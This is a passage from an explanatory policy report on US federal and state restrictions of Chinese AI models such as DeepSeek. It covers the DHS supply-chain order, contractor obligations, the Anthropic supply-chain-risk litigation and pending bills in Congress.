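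Mullin relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), under which a council of federal agencies reviews suppliers that may threaten national security and recommends whether to exclude them. Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The government issued its first order under the act only in 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company.

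Most of Mullin's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. He cited its servers in China, the personal information it collects when people open accounts, and the chance that government employees will type sensitive material into it. CyberScoop points out that some of these privacy concerns also apply to American AI models. Mullin also wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

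The order covers DeepSeek's own service and also requires agencies to remove third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That category appears to include an American company's tool that runs DeepSeek's weights in an American data center. Because agencies are choosing their own software, they do not have to show that such a tool sends anything to China.

Agencies can ask for an exception if they have a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, decides these requests. Agencies have 60 days from the order's issuance to apply, but it is unclear when that period began. If it began on July 24, it ended on September 22, four weeks before the public notice.

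Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". But the DHS order does not apply to private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*).

### Earlier bans on government use

The table lists the main government-use bans on DeepSeek for which the coverage is clear.

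| Issued by | In force since | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Governor of Virginia | February 2025 | DeepSeek's apps on state equipment, for employees and contractors, and on state wireless networks, for everyone |
| Congress | December 2025 | The DeepSeek app and its successors on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run |
| Defense Department | By July 2026 | Use by the department and its contractors |
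| Homeland Security | Summer 2026, published in October | Civilian agencies' purchases and systems, including third-party products built on DeepSeek |

States moved first. Executive officials in Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, and lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* bans any person from using DeepSeek's apps over state wireless networks, so it covers visitors' own phones as well as state equipment.

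States have wide power over their own devices and networks. In December 2023, a federal judge in Texas upheld the state's similar ban on TikTok against a challenge on behalf of professors at public universities. He ruled that the First Amendment allows the ban as a reasonable limit on the use of government property.

Congress's ban for the intelligence agencies covers the DeepSeek application and "any successor application or service", with exceptions for national security and research, according to AGORA. It might not cover a renamed model that someone else built from DeepSeek's weights. Mullin's order avoids this gap by covering products that other companies developed with DeepSeek.

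### How purchasing rules reach private companies

Contractors have to obey FASCSA orders too. A standard clause in federal contracts bars a company from supplying or using an excluded product in performing the contract, according to *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a note by the law firm PilieroMazza. The company must also check a government website for new orders during the contract.

An engineering firm whose programmers use a coding assistant built on DeepSeek could keep the assistant for private clients and forbid it on federal projects. But its programmers probably work on both and reuse code between them, so the firm would have to track which tool produced which code. For many firms, dropping the assistant everywhere would be cheaper than keeping two sets of tools and proving that they never mix.

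Unclear rules push companies in the same direction. According to a National Law Review article published after the Acronis order, regulators had not defined prohibited "use", so contractors had to guess. A 2023 contracting rule is clearer but broad. It forbids TikTok on any device used for work on a federal contract, including an employee's own phone.

The General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing deals for the whole government, proposed a contract clause in 2026 with new requirements on where AI systems come from. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, the clause would make contractors responsible for whether their commercial AI providers comply. Contractors would then have a reason to ask their suppliers about the models inside their products, which most companies never do now.

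Mullin's order names only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, so it does not cover Composer 2, the Cursor coding model built on a Moonshot model.

Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants to close this gap. In his July 29, 2026, letter to Lutnick, Cotton (2026) wrote that large defense contractors use Cursor's tools to build software for the Pentagon. He proposed extending the existing bans to more Chinese models and barring contractors across the government from using them. He also cited an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American startups build on Chinese models. That figure is hard to reconcile with the Y Combinator survey, in which fewer than half of responding founders used open-weight models from any country.

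Cotton wrote that the prohibition would send an "unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives". He did not specify whether contractors could still use Chinese models in their private business. A rule limited to federal work protects the government's systems. The government would need a stronger reason to regulate what contractors use for other customers, and challengers could cite *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, the ruling against President Clinton's order on contractors. Lutnick could not impose a government-wide rule alone, because other agencies write the standard contract clauses.

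### The label on Anthropic

The American developer Anthropic has brought the main court tests of these supply-chain powers. In March 2026 the Defense Department formally labeled it a supply-chain risk, after the dispute over its contract terms for Claude. The Pentagon cited two laws in its letters, a defense purchasing statute and a section of FASCSA, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts.

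In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the label under the defense statute in March and struck it down on August 27. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, but found that it had punished Anthropic for criticizing the government and had given the company no chance to respond first. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security" did not entitle officials to retaliate against critics (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking a contract with Anthropic after calling it a danger. By the spring, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the label and use the company's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

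The federal appeals court in Washington, which is hearing the challenge under FASCSA, has been more sympathetic to the government. On April 8 it refused to suspend the label while the case continued, which left contractors unable to use Claude on defense contracts, MeriTalk reported. The judges described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained" and were reluctant to manage how the military bought AI during a conflict. At a hearing on May 19, two of the three judges questioned whether a court could second-guess the Defense Secretary's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The case was still pending when Lin ruled in August.

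Critics of Lin's decision think she gave too little weight to the military's needs. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that it is risky to depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of its product.

Little of Lin's reasoning would help DeepSeek. It operates from China, so it has no First Amendment rights, and nothing suggests that Mullin was punishing it for criticism. The security council had also reviewed DeepSeek before he acted. An American vendor excluded because its product contains a DeepSeek model has a better argument, since the vendor has constitutional rights and the order does not name it or offer it a hearing. But the government could answer that it was rejecting a component and had not accused the vendor of anything. The Washington court's decision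 on Anthropic would matter more than Lin's because it concerns the act Mullin used.

The dispute is also the best evidence of how quickly a federal label can affect private choices. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk*, contractors scrambled to find out whether they could use Claude, deal with companies that used it, or include it in what they delivered. Many were using it outside any defense contract.

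### Bills that would go further

Several bills in the Congress that began in January 2025 would turn these measures into law or go beyond them. The most modest, S. 765, would have the White House budget office set rules for removing DeepSeek from executive agencies. It defines the banned application by reference to DeepSeek's parent, the Chinese investment firm High-Flyer, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Mullin's order has since done much of what the bill proposes for civilian agencies, although a later secretary could cancel it more easily than Congress could repeal a statute.

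The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would cover Chinese models in general. The security council that reviewed DeepSeek would publish and update a list of AI systems from foreign adversaries, and agencies could not buy or use a listed system without an exemption, such as one for research. Congress had not enacted a ban on Chinese models in federal systems by November 2026, so Representative John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, was still recommending one in that month's House report.

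Senator Josh Hawley's S. 321, introduced in January 2025 as DeepSeek's chatbot became popular, goes much further. It would ban importing AI technology developed in China and exporting American AI technology there. Read literally, it would make downloading a Chinese model's weights an unlawful import, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The bill covers model files that send no data to China as well as chatbots that do, so the data-collection argument that courts accepted for the TikTok law would not easily protect it from a First Amendment challenge.

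Hawley's bill has not become law either. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Deterrence without a ban

Purchasing rules and public warnings may change what companies do without any of these bills. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the administration would rely on "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes him as saying that officials need only "create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". He thought they should not frighten the largest cloud companies into dropping Chinese models, because startups would then turn to less reliable hosts.

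After Mullin's order became public, experts expected it to influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose, according to The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026). The prediction is plausible for banks, hospitals and defense suppliers, whose lawyers already avoid products that a regulator might question.

There is little evidence so far that warnings alone work on everyone else. The House committees still found wide use of Chinese models in November, four months after Bessent's threat, although much of their evidence came from earlier in the year. A startup with no federal customers and a large computing bill has little reason to give up a cheaper model because an official is worried about it.

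Critics object that this approach has part of the effect of a ban but avoids the legal tests that stopped the 2020 TikTok orders. A threat in a television interview needs no supporting record and gives a company no decision to challenge. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because the public learned of Mullin's order months after he issued it, and of the approved DeepSeek listing only through anonymous sources.

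Officials have good reasons to speak about risks before they have a rule. Buyers benefit when the government publishes test results, as CAISI has done, and companies can ignore a warning they find unconvincing. The objection to these warnings is much stronger when officials threaten to punish companies that ignore them.

Courts can sometimes intervene in those cases. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the gun-rights group sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressured insurers to drop it because of its advocacy. A researcher whose adapted Chinese model disappeared from a website after a federal threat might bring a similar claim. The researcher would have to prove that officials coerced the site, rather than persuaded it, in order to suppress speech. That would be very difficult if the site's managers had simply decided hosting the model was no longer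 worth the risk.
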